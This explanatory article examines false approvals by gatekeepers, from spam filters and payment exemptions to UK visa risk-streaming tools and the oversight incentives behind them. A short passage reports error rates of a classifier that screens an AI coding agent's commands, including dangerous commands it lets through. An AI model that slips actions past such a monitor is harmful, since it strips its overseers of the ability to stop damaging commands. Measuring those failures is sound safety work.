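# Errors of leniency in AI gatekeepers

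## What is an error of leniency?

An AI gatekeeper is a system that sorts incoming cases, such as visa applications, card payments, changes to a computer program or requests to a chatbot, into those it lets through and those it stops or sends for closer checks. Some gatekeepers use a model that has learned patterns from past cases. Others apply fixed rules that people wrote, and many only prepare a decision that an official then makes. Any of these systems can make an error of leniency, or false approval, which means letting through a case that it should have stopped. The opposite error, stopping a case that deserved to get through, is called a wrongful denial.

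### From a score to a decision

Many automated gatekeepers compute a number for each case and compare it with a cut-off. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on machine learning, explains this with a spam filter. A model gives every email a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that it is spam. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the filter switches from approving email to stopping it. With the threshold at 0.5, emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.95, only the email that scores 0.99 does, and the other reaches the inbox. By raising the threshold, the operator has chosen to let more doubtful mail through, with no change to the model or the emails.

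Phone unlocking also compares a score with a threshold, but a high score leads to acceptance rather than rejection. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps. The phone stores a mathematical template of its owner's finger or face, makes a new template at each attempt, and computes how similar the two are. It unlocks if the similarity score exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes a phone stricter but a spam filter more lenient, so readers need to know what the score measures to interpret "we raised the threshold".

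Good and bad cases usually overlap in their scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In NIST's example, a reasonable phone setting lets a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and locks the owner out once in 100,000. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

A second look at some of the cases shifts the balance too, and the direction depends on which cases get it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a gatekeeper that approves or blocks the commands of Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The gatekeeper is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first pass blocked. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands and let through 6.6% of dangerous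 ones. With both passes, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. The second pass could only push in that direction: it can turn a block into an approval, but it never sees the approvals. (The 17% rests on just 52 dangerous commands, so it is a rough number.)

### Four outcomes, four rates

Two possible decisions and two possible truths make four outcomes.

| | The case deserves approval | The case deserves refusal |
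|---|---|---|
| **Gatekeeper approves** | Correct approval | Error of leniency (false approval) |
| **Gatekeeper stops** | Wrongful denial | Correct denial |

The table's columns give the two basic error rates. The false-accept rate is the proportion of cases the gatekeeper approves among those it should stop. The wrongful-denial rate is the proportion it stops among those it should approve. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that supervises AI agents, defines the same pair for a gate that checks whether an agent's work is sound, and says both must be reported. A gate that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero but is useless. The paper ranks a gate that accepts everything as worse, even though its wrongful-denial rate is zero, because it also certifies broken work.

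The base rate is the share of all incoming cases that the gatekeeper should stop. The error share of approvals, calculated from the top row of the table, is the share of approved cases that the gatekeeper should have stopped.

Human gatekeepers also have a false-accept rate, and it can be very high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an assistant that asked permission to run commands. In each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one, as a planted test case that the gate should stop. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, a false-accept rate of about 86%. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, a false-accept rate of 11%. The testers may have been laxer than they would be at work, because they had no codebase of their own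 at stake. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, but neither error rate can be calculated from that figure alone, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

### One error under several names

An error of leniency is called a false positive in some fields and a false negative in others. A positive result means that the system detected what it was built to detect, which differs between systems. A phone checks for a match with its owner, so a stranger who gets in is a false positive. A spam filter checks for spam, so a junk message that reaches the inbox is a false negative. For fingerprint software, the name depends on how the software is used. When police search a database for prints from a crime scene, a culprit they miss is a false negative.

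Biometrics has a clearer pair of terms. NIST's *false accept rate (FAR)* defines that rate as the share of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms, and NIST's *false reject rate* is the share of truthful claims that it denies. Work on fraud and safety mostly uses "false negative". Anthropic uses it for dangerous actions that its classifier lets through, and FinTech Global's *Are false negatives a silent threat inside AI-powered compliance?* uses it for suspicious deals that a bank's screening misses. In drug regulation, the same kind of error is treated as a false positive. *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, a study of how regulators approve products, calls approving a bad product a Type I error, which is the statistical term for a false positive.

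Content moderators call an error of leniency under-enforcement. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews decisions by the social media company Meta, describes a Facebook post in Polish that showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta left the post up, and the Board overturned that decision. In the Board's account, Meta's automated systems had missed the reference to suicide. The paper also describes a case of the opposite error, over-enforcement, in which a classifier trained to detect nudity removed an Instagram picture that taught people the symptoms of breast cancer. Unlike visa applicants, posts don't need prior permission, so an "approval" in moderation may mean only that a post was not removed.

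### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a permit and 2,000 of them are ineligible, a base rate of 2%. The gatekeeper stops 1,400 of the ineligible applicants and approves the other 600. It also stops 1,960 of the 98,000 eligible applicants. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are typical of gates where bad cases are rare.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total | Share of these decisions that is wrong |
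|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 96,040 | 600 | 96,640 | 0.62% |
| **Stopped** | 1,960 | 1,400 | 3,360 | 58% |
| **Total** | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2.6% |

The false-accept rate is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. The wrongful-denial rate is 1,960 out of 98,000, or 2%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 97.4%.

That last number is high even though nearly a third of the ineligible applicants got in. Accuracy is an average over all cases, and 98 of every 100 cases here are eligible, so it depends almost entirely on how the gate handles eligible applicants. A gate that approved everyone without checking would be 98% accurate, slightly better than the working gate. Google makes the same point with a model meant to detect something that occurs 1% of the time. If the model never flags anything, it is 99% accurate but useless.

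The right-hand column matters to anyone who has to check the gate's work. A random sample of 100 denials will contain about 58 mistakes on average. Only about one approval in 161 is false, so a random sample of 100 approvals has a slightly better than even chance of containing no mistakes at all. A supervisor who has limited hours and wants to correct as many errors as possible will sensibly spend them on denials. But the organisation then learns how often its denials are wrong and not how often its approvals are, a distortion that statisticians call verification bias, and the 600 false approvals among the 96,640 go uncorrected.

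The example also shows how easy it is to confuse the false-accept rate (30%) with the error share of approvals (0.62%). Both count the same 600 people, but the first divides them by everyone who should have been refused and the second by everyone who was approved. A manager can therefore truthfully say that more than 99% of approvals are correct, even though an ineligible applicant has a 30% chance of being approved. The manager's figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because 98% of approvals would be correct with no gate at all.

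The two rates move separately as well. Write *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false-accept rate and *d* for the wrongful-denial rate. Then:

error share of approvals = *ba* / (*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*))

If the gate stays the same but the base rate rises from 2% to 10%, perhaps because word has spread that the permit is easy to get, the error share of approvals rises from 0.62% to about 3.3%. If the base rate falls to 0.2%, the error share drops to about 0.06%. In all three situations the gate passes 30% of ineligible applicants. A low error share may therefore mean that the gate is good, or only that few ineligible people have applied.

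### How a gate acquires a fast lane

An error of leniency does less harm if a later check can still catch it. Many systems deliberately create a fast lane, where the cases that look safest get little or no further checking. Three designs do this, and they often occur together.

In approve-only automation, software can approve an application, but only a person can refuse one. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses its models to approve straightforward cases and never to refuse automatically, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the process for visitor records. A tool approves the eligibility of the most routine applicants, using rules written by officers and rules generated by machine learning. Officers assess everyone else and approve most of them. In the routine cases, an officer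 then runs the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision, and may overturn the tool's finding on eligibility, so a false approval is never the tool's error alone. For some other types of application, IRCC automates the whole approval, including the final decision, using rules written by its officers.

The European Union has written a similar design into law for ETIAS, its planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. Under Article 21, *Results of the automated processing*, the central system automatically authorises travel if its checks produce no hits, and otherwise sends the application for further processing. If a hit comes from the system's risk indicators, Article 26 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires national authorities to assess the application individually and forbids them to decide it automatically. In *ETIAS/EES*, Frontex, the EU's border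 agency, says it expects about 97% of applications to go through automatically. The system is not yet running, and Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reports that the European Commission has postponed it again without setting a new date.

Under this design, leniency is the only error that the automated step can make final without a person's involvement. The approval of a bad application may stand, whereas a good application that the machine fails to approve goes to an officer. The review takes the officer's time and makes the applicant wait longer, but nobody has been refused.

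A second design sorts cases into tiers and checks the low-risk tiers more lightly. Online payments in the EU normally require strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment company skip this step if its risk score for the transaction is low, the amount is under a limit and there are no warning signs, such as an unusual location. Claude Code's auto mode also uses tiers. It does not send file reads, or edits inside the project folder, to the classifier, on the grounds that reading changes nothing and a programmer can review the edits later.

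Under the payment rules, a company whose fraud rate stays above a reference level for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption from full authentication for the type and size of payment concerned. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments, so it measures the share of approvals that were errors, weighted by money. It does not measure the fraction of attempted fraud that succeeds. It also combines payments that went through full authentication with those that skipped it, although companies must record the fraud under each exemption separately.

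The third design, lasting trusted status, applies one approval to later cases. Under Article 13 of the same regulation, a payer must use strong authentication to add a payee to a trusted list, but later payments to that payee can skip it. Mondaq's *EU Reaches Compromise on PSD3 and PSR* indicates that the successor rules keep this exemption and the one for low-risk transactions. Global Entry, the US programme for frequent travellers, requires a thorough background check at the start and a quick identity check at each arrival. In Canada, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) identifies certain people whom the department had approved to visit in the previous ten years as candidates for streamlined processing, though an officer still makes the final decision. Programmers using Claude Code can create trusted status with a click,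 and Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off its permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these standing permissions because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

The decision to give a payee trusted status matters more than error rates show, because the false-accept rate counts a wrongly trusted payee only once, when the payee is listed, no matter how many payments follow. A correct decision can also become wrong later if someone else takes over an honest payee's account.

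## Why does oversight look mainly at wrongful denials?

People who are wrongly denied a loan, a permit or a benefit have a reason to object and usually know whom to write to, while people who wrongly receive one have every reason to keep quiet. An overseer who relies on complaints will therefore hear about wrongful denials but very little about errors of leniency. Political scientists and economists have studied this imbalance since the 1980s, mostly in human officials. Their work supports both the claim that overseers see fewer errors of leniency and the separate claim that gatekeepers who fear complaints make more of them.

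### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard terms for kinds of oversight come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators examine an agency's work directly, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens and interest groups to report trouble. Congress did little patrolling, and critics took this to mean that it had lost control of the agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz disagreed, because fire alarms can keep agencies under control while taking much less of legislators' time and effort.

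McCubbins himself later examined the weaknesses of fire alarms. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that an overseer who relies on informants has to know what they stand to gain, because anyone with a motive to mislead will have the opportunity. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, adds that fire alarms are by definition groups that the agency's decisions affect. When a gatekeeper wrongly approves an applicant, that applicant is often the only outsider who knows that the decision was wrong. Other people may suffer from it later, such as the victims of a fraudster whose account a bank should not have opened, but they seldom know that a gatekeeper could have stopped him.

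### Officials who fear complaints

An official who gets in trouble only when clients complain can avoid trouble by approving their requests. Prendergast (2003) modeled this incentive mathematically in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*. In the model, an official decides whether a client gets a benefit, which every client wants, eligible or not. A supervisor can find out whether the client is eligible only by investigating, and the official is penalized only if an investigation shows that she was wrong.

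Suppose the official judges cases correctly with probability *q*, and her evidence says that this client should be refused. If she refuses, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The client then complains, and the supervisor investigates with probability *c*. If she approves against her own evidence, she is wrong with the higher probability *q*, but nobody complains. The supervisor will find the mistake only by checking approvals that have drawn no complaint, which he does with probability *s*. She has no reason to cheat as long as

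(1 − *q*) × *c* ≤ *q* × *s*

Take an official who is right 80% of the time and a supervisor who investigates every complaint but checks only 5% of approvals. An honest refusal carries a 20% risk of a penalty. Approving someone she believes to be ineligible carries a 4% risk, so she approves. To keep her honest, the supervisor would have to check at least 25% of approvals. That is more than he would choose if he cared only about finding mistakes, because most approvals are correct and checking them turns up little. (With the cost function that Prendergast uses for his examples, the supervisor would choose 20%, and the same shortfall appears at every level of accuracy short of perfection.)

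In Prendergast's solution, the organisation ignores some complaints, including justified ones, and checks more approvals than their error rate alone would warrant. It then investigates more cases overall, corrects fewer mistakes, and refuses more clients than it otherwise would. The model therefore explains what goes wrong in an organisation that neglects its approvals, but does not predict that a well-run one will neglect them.

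The Los Angeles police later provided a test. After a corruption scandal, the department began in 1998 to investigate every complaint against an officer. In late 2002 it let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) found that arrests per crime fell by 40% between 1998 and late 2002 and returned to their old level by 2006. Officers called what they did in the period of decline "drive and wave". In the county sheriff's department, which had made no such change, the arrest rate barely moved, even at the nine stations surrounded by Los Angeles police territory.

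Some of the missing arrests may not have been worth making, since officers who use excessive force also make more arrests. But homicides in the city rose by 49% from 1998 to 2002, while those in the sheriff's area stayed flat. City homicides fell by 30% in the three years after the department relaxed the policy. Prendergast is cautious about comparing the two areas because their homicide trends differed beforehand. The evidence that officers responded to the threat of complaints is much stronger than the evidence on how their response affected crime.

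Concern for reputation can produce the same bias without any formal penalty. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2009) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also to look competent to future employers or professional peers. The company she regulates knows the facts and publicises her mistakes only when they hurt it. Able regulators don't mind, because scrutiny shows their good judgement. Less able ones know that a tough decision might expose them, so they sometimes choose the generous one whatever their evidence suggests.

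Leaver tested this on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in US states. When a utility's costs fall, a commission can be tough by opening a formal review that could lower its prices, or generous by doing nothing. Commissioners on short terms will soon need another job, so they should care more about their reputation and open fewer reviews. *Squawking & Capture*, the Cicero Institute think tank's commentary on the paper, reports that in states that shortened commissioners' terms during the 1980s, the share of utilities facing a review fell from about 64% in 1982 to about 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from about 57% to 25%. The difference between the two declines is large but only weakly statistically significant.

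An earlier version of the paper, Leaver (2007), also found the effect where the theory predicts it. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points for utilities with the lowest operating expenses and made no difference for those with the highest. This counts against the idea that regulators go easy on companies in return for favours, because longer terms should then make them more lenient. It doesn't prove that fear of criticism is the cause. New commissioners may open fewer reviews because they are still learning the job, and Leaver calls that part of the interpretation a "thornier question".

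All of this evidence is about people. A classifier has no career to protect, but the managers who set its threshold do, and they also read the complaints. If every complaint is about a wrongful denial, they always have a reason to make the system more lenient and get no signal that they have gone too far. This extension to automated gatekeepers is plausible, but neither Prendergast nor Leaver tests it.

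### What the law gives a refused person

Laws on automated decisions often rely on the people affected to report errors. These laws entitle people to know when a decision has gone against them, to be given the reasons and to challenge it. Four examples show how far these rights depend on a refusal and how each legal system handles approvals.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. An approved applicant learns of the approval but gets no reasons. For most home loans, however, a separate rule addresses false approvals by requiring the lender to make a reasonable effort to establish that the borrower can repay. A borrower who gets into difficulty can use the lender's failure to make that effort as a defence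 against foreclosure, which gives some wrongly approved people a way to complain.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the subject of a decision based on a high-risk AI system a right to an explanation if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who is pleased with an approval has no reason to use this right, and a third party whom the approval puts at risk doesn't have it, because they were not the subject of the decision. The Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight apply to approvals too, but they don't give outsiders a right to have a particular approval examined.

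The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general start date, but an amendment has moved the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as migration, employment and essential services to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so on a literal reading it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them were also postponed. A refused applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

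Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to tell clients how they can challenge a decision. It also requires them to explain individual decisions, but this duty centres on refusals, so a tool that can only approve, like those of the immigration department, will rarely trigger it. Departments must also monitor the outcomes of their systems on a schedule, which can include approvals if the department decides to look at them.

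Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision. Arizona and Texas have passed similar laws. All these laws still let insurers use software to approve treatment, so they push insurers towards automating only approvals. California also requires periodic reviews of how the software performs, but it doesn't specifically require anyone to sample the software's approvals.

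Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello and colleagues propose going further by automating the approval of clearly allowable requests. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US public insurance for older people, insurers approved more than 93% of requests for advance permission between 2019 and 2023. When patients or doctors appealed against a denial, they won 82% of the time. That figure covers only contested denials, so it is not the share of all denials that were wrong. There is no equivalent figure for approvals, because nobody appeals against them. But insurers have a financial reason to look for false approvals themselves, since they pay for the treatment.

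In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, a paper on AI in benefit decisions, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) criticise rules that attach the same package of rights to every use of AI. They recommend that agencies also check a random sample of the AI's outputs for errors. Such a sample would include approvals in proportion to their number, whether or not anyone had complained.

### The case for watching denials

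Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates accusations. From 2015 the welfare agency compared the income people had reported every two weeks with annual totals from the tax office. It spread each annual total evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned money while on benefits. The agency then demanded repayment, and recipients had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The method was a crude, fixed rule that involved no machine learning.

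In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Complaints can reveal wrongful denials, but someone has to act on them. Recipients had complained loudly since the end of 2016, yet the government kept the scheme running until November 2019, when it faced defeat in court.

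Martin and colleagues write that an automated system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, and that some reported fines as high as $100,000.

Harm on this scale falls on identifiable people, many of them poor, who did nothing wrong. Taxpayers or other customers often share the cost of a false approval, so each pays little. When bad cases are rare, as in the permit example, a reviewer with limited hours will correct more mistakes by checking denials.

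But Robodebt was itself a search for errors of leniency, meant to recover benefits that the agency believed it had wrongly paid. The government cared a great deal about false approvals and used a bad method to find them, which wrongly accused many people. So governments do not always overlook leniency.

### Where false approvals get the blame

In drug regulation, by contrast, oversight looks mainly at wrongful approvals. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had held up the drug's approval in the United States, and Congress tightened the law. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he could find no congressional inquiry into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were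 too many to count.

Patients injured by a bad drug can be photographed and can testify, but those who die while a good drug is still under review usually don't know that it exists. AIDS was an exception. Withholding good drugs had harmed patients before, but AIDS patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and in 1988 they and their supporters protested outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency introduced faster routes to approval over the following years.

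Lenders also watch their approvals closely. When a borrower defaults, the lender has a record of the mistake and a loss in its accounts. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses some interest income but never finds out, because it has no repayment data on people it refuses. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Left to themselves, lenders would learn far more about their false approvals than about their wrongful denials. Notices partly make up for this by giving refused applicants something to dispute.

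The US food-aid programme, SNAP, is a third case. Federal rules require states to audit samples of both payments and denials, but only payment errors can cost a state money. Yet denials have the worse record. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of denials in 2022 rested on an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice.

### Does a narrower rule fit?

These cases show that oversight does not always favour those who were refused. A narrower rule would be that oversight neglects errors with no identifiable complainant and no recorded outcome. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) gives a theoretical basis for something similar. In its analysis, lopsided information from outside leads to lopsided political control, and the imbalance need not favour leniency.

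| Gatekeeper | After a false approval | After a wrongful denial | Error that gets less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulator | Injured patients complain; doctors report side effects | The company complains; most patients never know; no outcome | Wrongful denial |
| Lender | No complaint from the borrower; the default is on record | The applicant can complain; no outcome | Neither is ignored |
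| US food aid | No complaint; audits find overpayments | The household can appeal; audits find errors | Wrongful denial |
| Visitor visas | No complaint; usually no outcome | The applicant or a host complains; no outcome | False approval |

The rule works for lenders and visas, but it needs a qualification for drugs. A company whose drug the regulator refuses will complain with great determination whether or not the refusal was right, so an overseer learns little from its protest. Lupia and McCubbins describe this problem of motive. A complaint draws useful attention to an error only if the overseer has some reason to believe it.

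Food aid is an exception to this pattern. Wrongful approvals and wrongful denials both leave a record, and a refused household can appeal, but the financial penalties apply only to errors in payments. This is probably because the federal government bears the cost of overpayments, which makes it an unusually powerful complainant. Lenders and insurers are in the same position when they lose their own money on a wrongful approval.

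The police evidence also fits the rule only partly. Arrests for drug and prostitution offences, which have no victim to protest when an officer drives past, did fall somewhat more than arrests for other crimes. But Prendergast found that arrests for violent crime, which does have victims, fell as much as those for less serious crime. He argues that the new policy had given suspects more voice and done little for victims. Evidently, having someone who can complain matters only if the complaint has consequences for the gatekeeper.

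Governments can fund someone to challenge lenient decisions when nobody else will. When a pricing decision is too generous to an electricity utility, each customer loses too little to fight it. For this reason, 33 US states have set up publicly funded consumer advocates since the early 1970s (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013). These advocates can intervene in price reviews and appeal to the courts against the regulator's decision.

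If a visitor obtains a visa by deception and then goes home on time, nothing in the records shows that the approval was a mistake. In Britain, even the department's own checks did not cover approvals.

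## What happens in the low-risk lane of a visa system?

Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sorted visa applications by risk with a program called the streaming tool. The tool followed a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and rated each application green, amber or red. Staff updated it with feedback from colleagues and with data on known abuses, such as visitors who had broken the conditions of earlier visas. An officer made every decision to grant or refuse a visa, including every false approval, but the colour affected how fast the officer had to work, which papers stayed on file and whether a manager looked at the result.

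### Green, amber and red

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes how two visa offices used the tool. David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose staff can examine the Home Office's files. The figures below are for visit visas at the Croydon office, in south London, in January and February 2017.

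| Colour | Applications | Share granted | Daily target per officer | Documents kept after a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (low risk) | 13,560 | 96.36% | 75 | None |
| Amber (medium risk) | 3,662 | 81.08% | 35 | Copies of relevant ones |
| Red (high risk) | 6,421 | 48.59% | 25 | Copies of relevant ones |

None of these percentages is an error rate. A 96% grant rate for green applications could result from a tool that is good at picking out honest visitors, or from officers who simply trust the colour. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to re-examine the green grants, or hide the colour from some officers and see whether they decided differently.

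Officers granted almost half of the red cases, so they clearly didn't treat red as an order to refuse. Among people applying to settle in Britain, they granted a larger share of reds (72%) than of ambers (62.5%). The effect of a green rating on their decisions is harder to judge. Staff told the inspectors that the colour was usually right but only a guide. Yet when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them. Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes and overlook the rest.

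The pace made this more likely. At their busiest, in late 2016, officers in Istanbul averaged 137 visit decisions a day, which Bolt calculates as just over three minutes each. Managers replied that they had borrowed extra staff and that some people had probably worked longer days. By the same calculation, the target of 70 to 75 green cases a day, depending on the office, allowed about six minutes per case, whereas a red case at Croydon got about 17. Istanbul also had a "super green" category for people who had visited Britain before and were applying in similar circumstances. Junior staff could decide these cases, with a target of 100 a day.

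### Checking only the surprises

A manager had to approve any decision that went against an application's colour, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one, before the applicant heard of it. Five managers at Croydon had more than 3,600 such decisions to review in two months. No rule required them to check green applications that officers had granted. Officers granted about 13,000 of these in the same period, more than two thirds of all the visit visas granted at Croydon.

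This arrangement treats disagreement between the officer and the tool as a sign of a mistake. It can catch an officer's mistake when the tool rated the case correctly. But both may misjudge an ineligible applicant with a tidy travel history, leaving no disagreement for a manager to notice.

The rules also provided for full reviews of randomly picked cases after the decision, but set no minimum number. Croydon's managers told the inspectors they had been too short of staff to do any.

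Even a manager with time to review these decisions would have found little to check. Under the guidance, officers were to keep no copies of documents when they granted a green application, and to record their reasons in a note instead. At Croydon, inspectors read 40 notes on granted visit visas and found 25 incomplete or generic. Thirteen consisted of nearly identical pasted text saying that the officer was satisfied with the evidence, without describing it. None of the 40 notes from Istanbul had this fault, although officers there worked under the same guidance, so local practice was at least partly responsible.

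One Croydon note concerned a man who wanted to visit his British wife for three months. His bank activity did not match his claimed income, and his wife, who was going to pay for everything, had just over £400 in the bank. The tool had rated him amber. According to the note, staff had completed extra checks, but the Home Office later admitted that they had made none and added that the man had stayed for only 30 days. The inspectors did not accept the short stay as support for the decision to grant the visa. They thought it counted against the decision, because he had said he would stay for three months.

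Anyone counting errors of leniency in visas can judge an approval by the evidence the officer had or by what the visitor later did. These standards can give different results, because a visitor with a hopeless application may still go home on time, and one with an excellent application may overstay. A review of the file bears only on the first standard, and departure records bear directly only on the second.

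The inspectors sampled more refusals than grants. They first examined 153 grants and 157 refusals, and disputed three of the grants and 11 of the refusals. On their visits to the two offices, they examined another 99 decisions, all refusals, and disputed 16. Officers may have made fewer mistakes when they granted visas, but the missing papers may also have hidden some of those mistakes, since the inspectors could not confirm from the file that the decision was reasonable in 81 of the 409 cases. When they did dispute a grant, the Home Office could do little about it, because the traveller had probably already used the visa.

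Bolt recommended that the Home Office close the gap in its checks on granted green cases. The inspectorate later called for quality assurance that covered all three colour ratings. In 2020 the Home Office dropped the tool while campaigners were challenging it in court as discriminatory.

### CARS, the successor

The Home Office now uses the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) to sort visit applications and some student applications into "complex" and "non-complex". *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) describes how it worked in mid-2025. The Home Office received 4.23 million visit applications between January 2024 and June 2025, and CARS routed 21.2% of them as complex. The other 3.3 million went mainly to junior officers, whose initial course lasts five days, compared with twelve for their senior colleagues.

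Officers still decide every case. They can ask for extra checks on a non-complex application or pass it to a senior colleague, and for these reasons the Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool. The inspectors agreed that CARS helps the department use its staff efficiently, but pointed out that the routing affects how much scrutiny an application receives.

Daily targets for visit visas ranged from 35 to 80 decisions for non-complex cases and from 22 to 35 for complex ones. Some junior officers on student visas felt that senior managers expected them to grant every non-complex application. Officers on work visas, where the Home Office was not yet using CARS, said that colleagues did not always ask for checks or interviews when they should, because granting the visa was quicker. An application that an officer sent for checks did not count towards that day's total. Under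 such a target, an officer has a reason to approve doubtful cases even if no refused applicant ever complains. The inspectors saw no sign that the Home Office had tried to find out whether the targets led to more overstaying.

CARS compares each applicant with a set of risk profiles, of which there were more than 200 for visit visas. Staff build these mainly from two groups of past applicants: people who arrived on a visa and then claimed asylum, and people whom officers refused for deception, such as submitting false documents. The profiles leave out overstaying because the Home Office does not consider its overstaying data reliable. Its exit records miss some departures, including some through Ireland, and it has published no figures from them since 2020. CARS does look for signs that an applicant has overstayed before, but the Home Office cannot use the profiles to spot first-time applicants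 who resemble past overstayers.

Both sources of data have a weakness. Officers find deception mostly in applications that they examine closely. If they check one group of applicants only lightly, they will find little deception in it, and the group will continue to look safe. This would be verification bias built into the gatekeeper, although the inspectors did not test whether it happens in CARS. Asylum claims partly protect against this bias, because they come to light however lightly an officer checked the visa application. But they are an imperfect sign of a false approval. Visa managers assume that anyone who claims asylum within 12 months of getting a visa never meant to comply with it, although conditions at home can change after someone has left.

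Managers checked more approvals than in 2017. On one day each month, they reviewed at least 25% of an experienced officer's non-complex visit visa decisions, whether grants or refusals, and at least 50% of the complex ones. For an officer who works 20 days a month, the 25% minimum works out to about one in 80 non-complex decisions. Managers reviewed a random 2% of work visa decisions.

Student visas still had the old imbalance. Managers had to review every refusal but only three other decisions per officer per month. A junior officer with a target of 45 to 60 decisions a day makes at least 900 in a month, so the minimum sample was no more than one in 300. The Home Office told the inspectors that it has since changed these rules, so that managers no longer have to review every refusal and now review some grants.

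### A hundred overstayers

The inspectors also traced 100 overstayers back to the applications that got them into Britain. They started with a list of 19,235 people who had needed a visa and whom the Home Office had served with a removal notice for overstaying in the year to February 2025. They narrowed the list to visit, temporary-work and short-term student visas granted since January 2023, then picked 100 cases at random in proportion to the number of overstayers on each route.

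In 69 of the 100 cases, officers requested no extra checks, such as verifying a bank statement or interviewing the applicant. They sent documents for verification in 22 cases, but in six of those the reply was inconclusive or never came. Only five cases had a recorded quality check. In two of these, a manager had overturned the officer's decision to refuse the visa.

The inspectors cannot calculate a false-accept rate from these numbers, because that rate is the proportion of ineligible applicants whom officers approved. They sampled only approved applicants, so the proportion in their sample is 100%, and the ineligible applicants whom officers refused are missing. Even with the refused applicants' files, nobody could say which of them would have overstayed, because they never received a visa. Lenders face the same problem, known as selective labels, when they refuse a borrower.

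The sample cannot show what share of approvals were errors either, because it also omits the visitors who went home. The 19,235 notices equal less than 1% of the 2.2 million visit visas that the Home Office granted in a year, but that figure is not an error rate. The notices cover many kinds of visa from several years, and they include only people whom the authorities had found.

The 69% is also hard to interpret without data on the visitors who went home. It would be evidence against light checking only if those visitors had been checked more often than the overstayers, and they may have been checked less often. Across the temporary-work routes, the Home Office sent only about 7% of applications for interviews or other checks, whereas 31% of the sampled overstayers had received some. The comparison is rough because the sample mixes several routes, but it suggests that officers had checked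 these people more than most, perhaps because they already had doubts about them.

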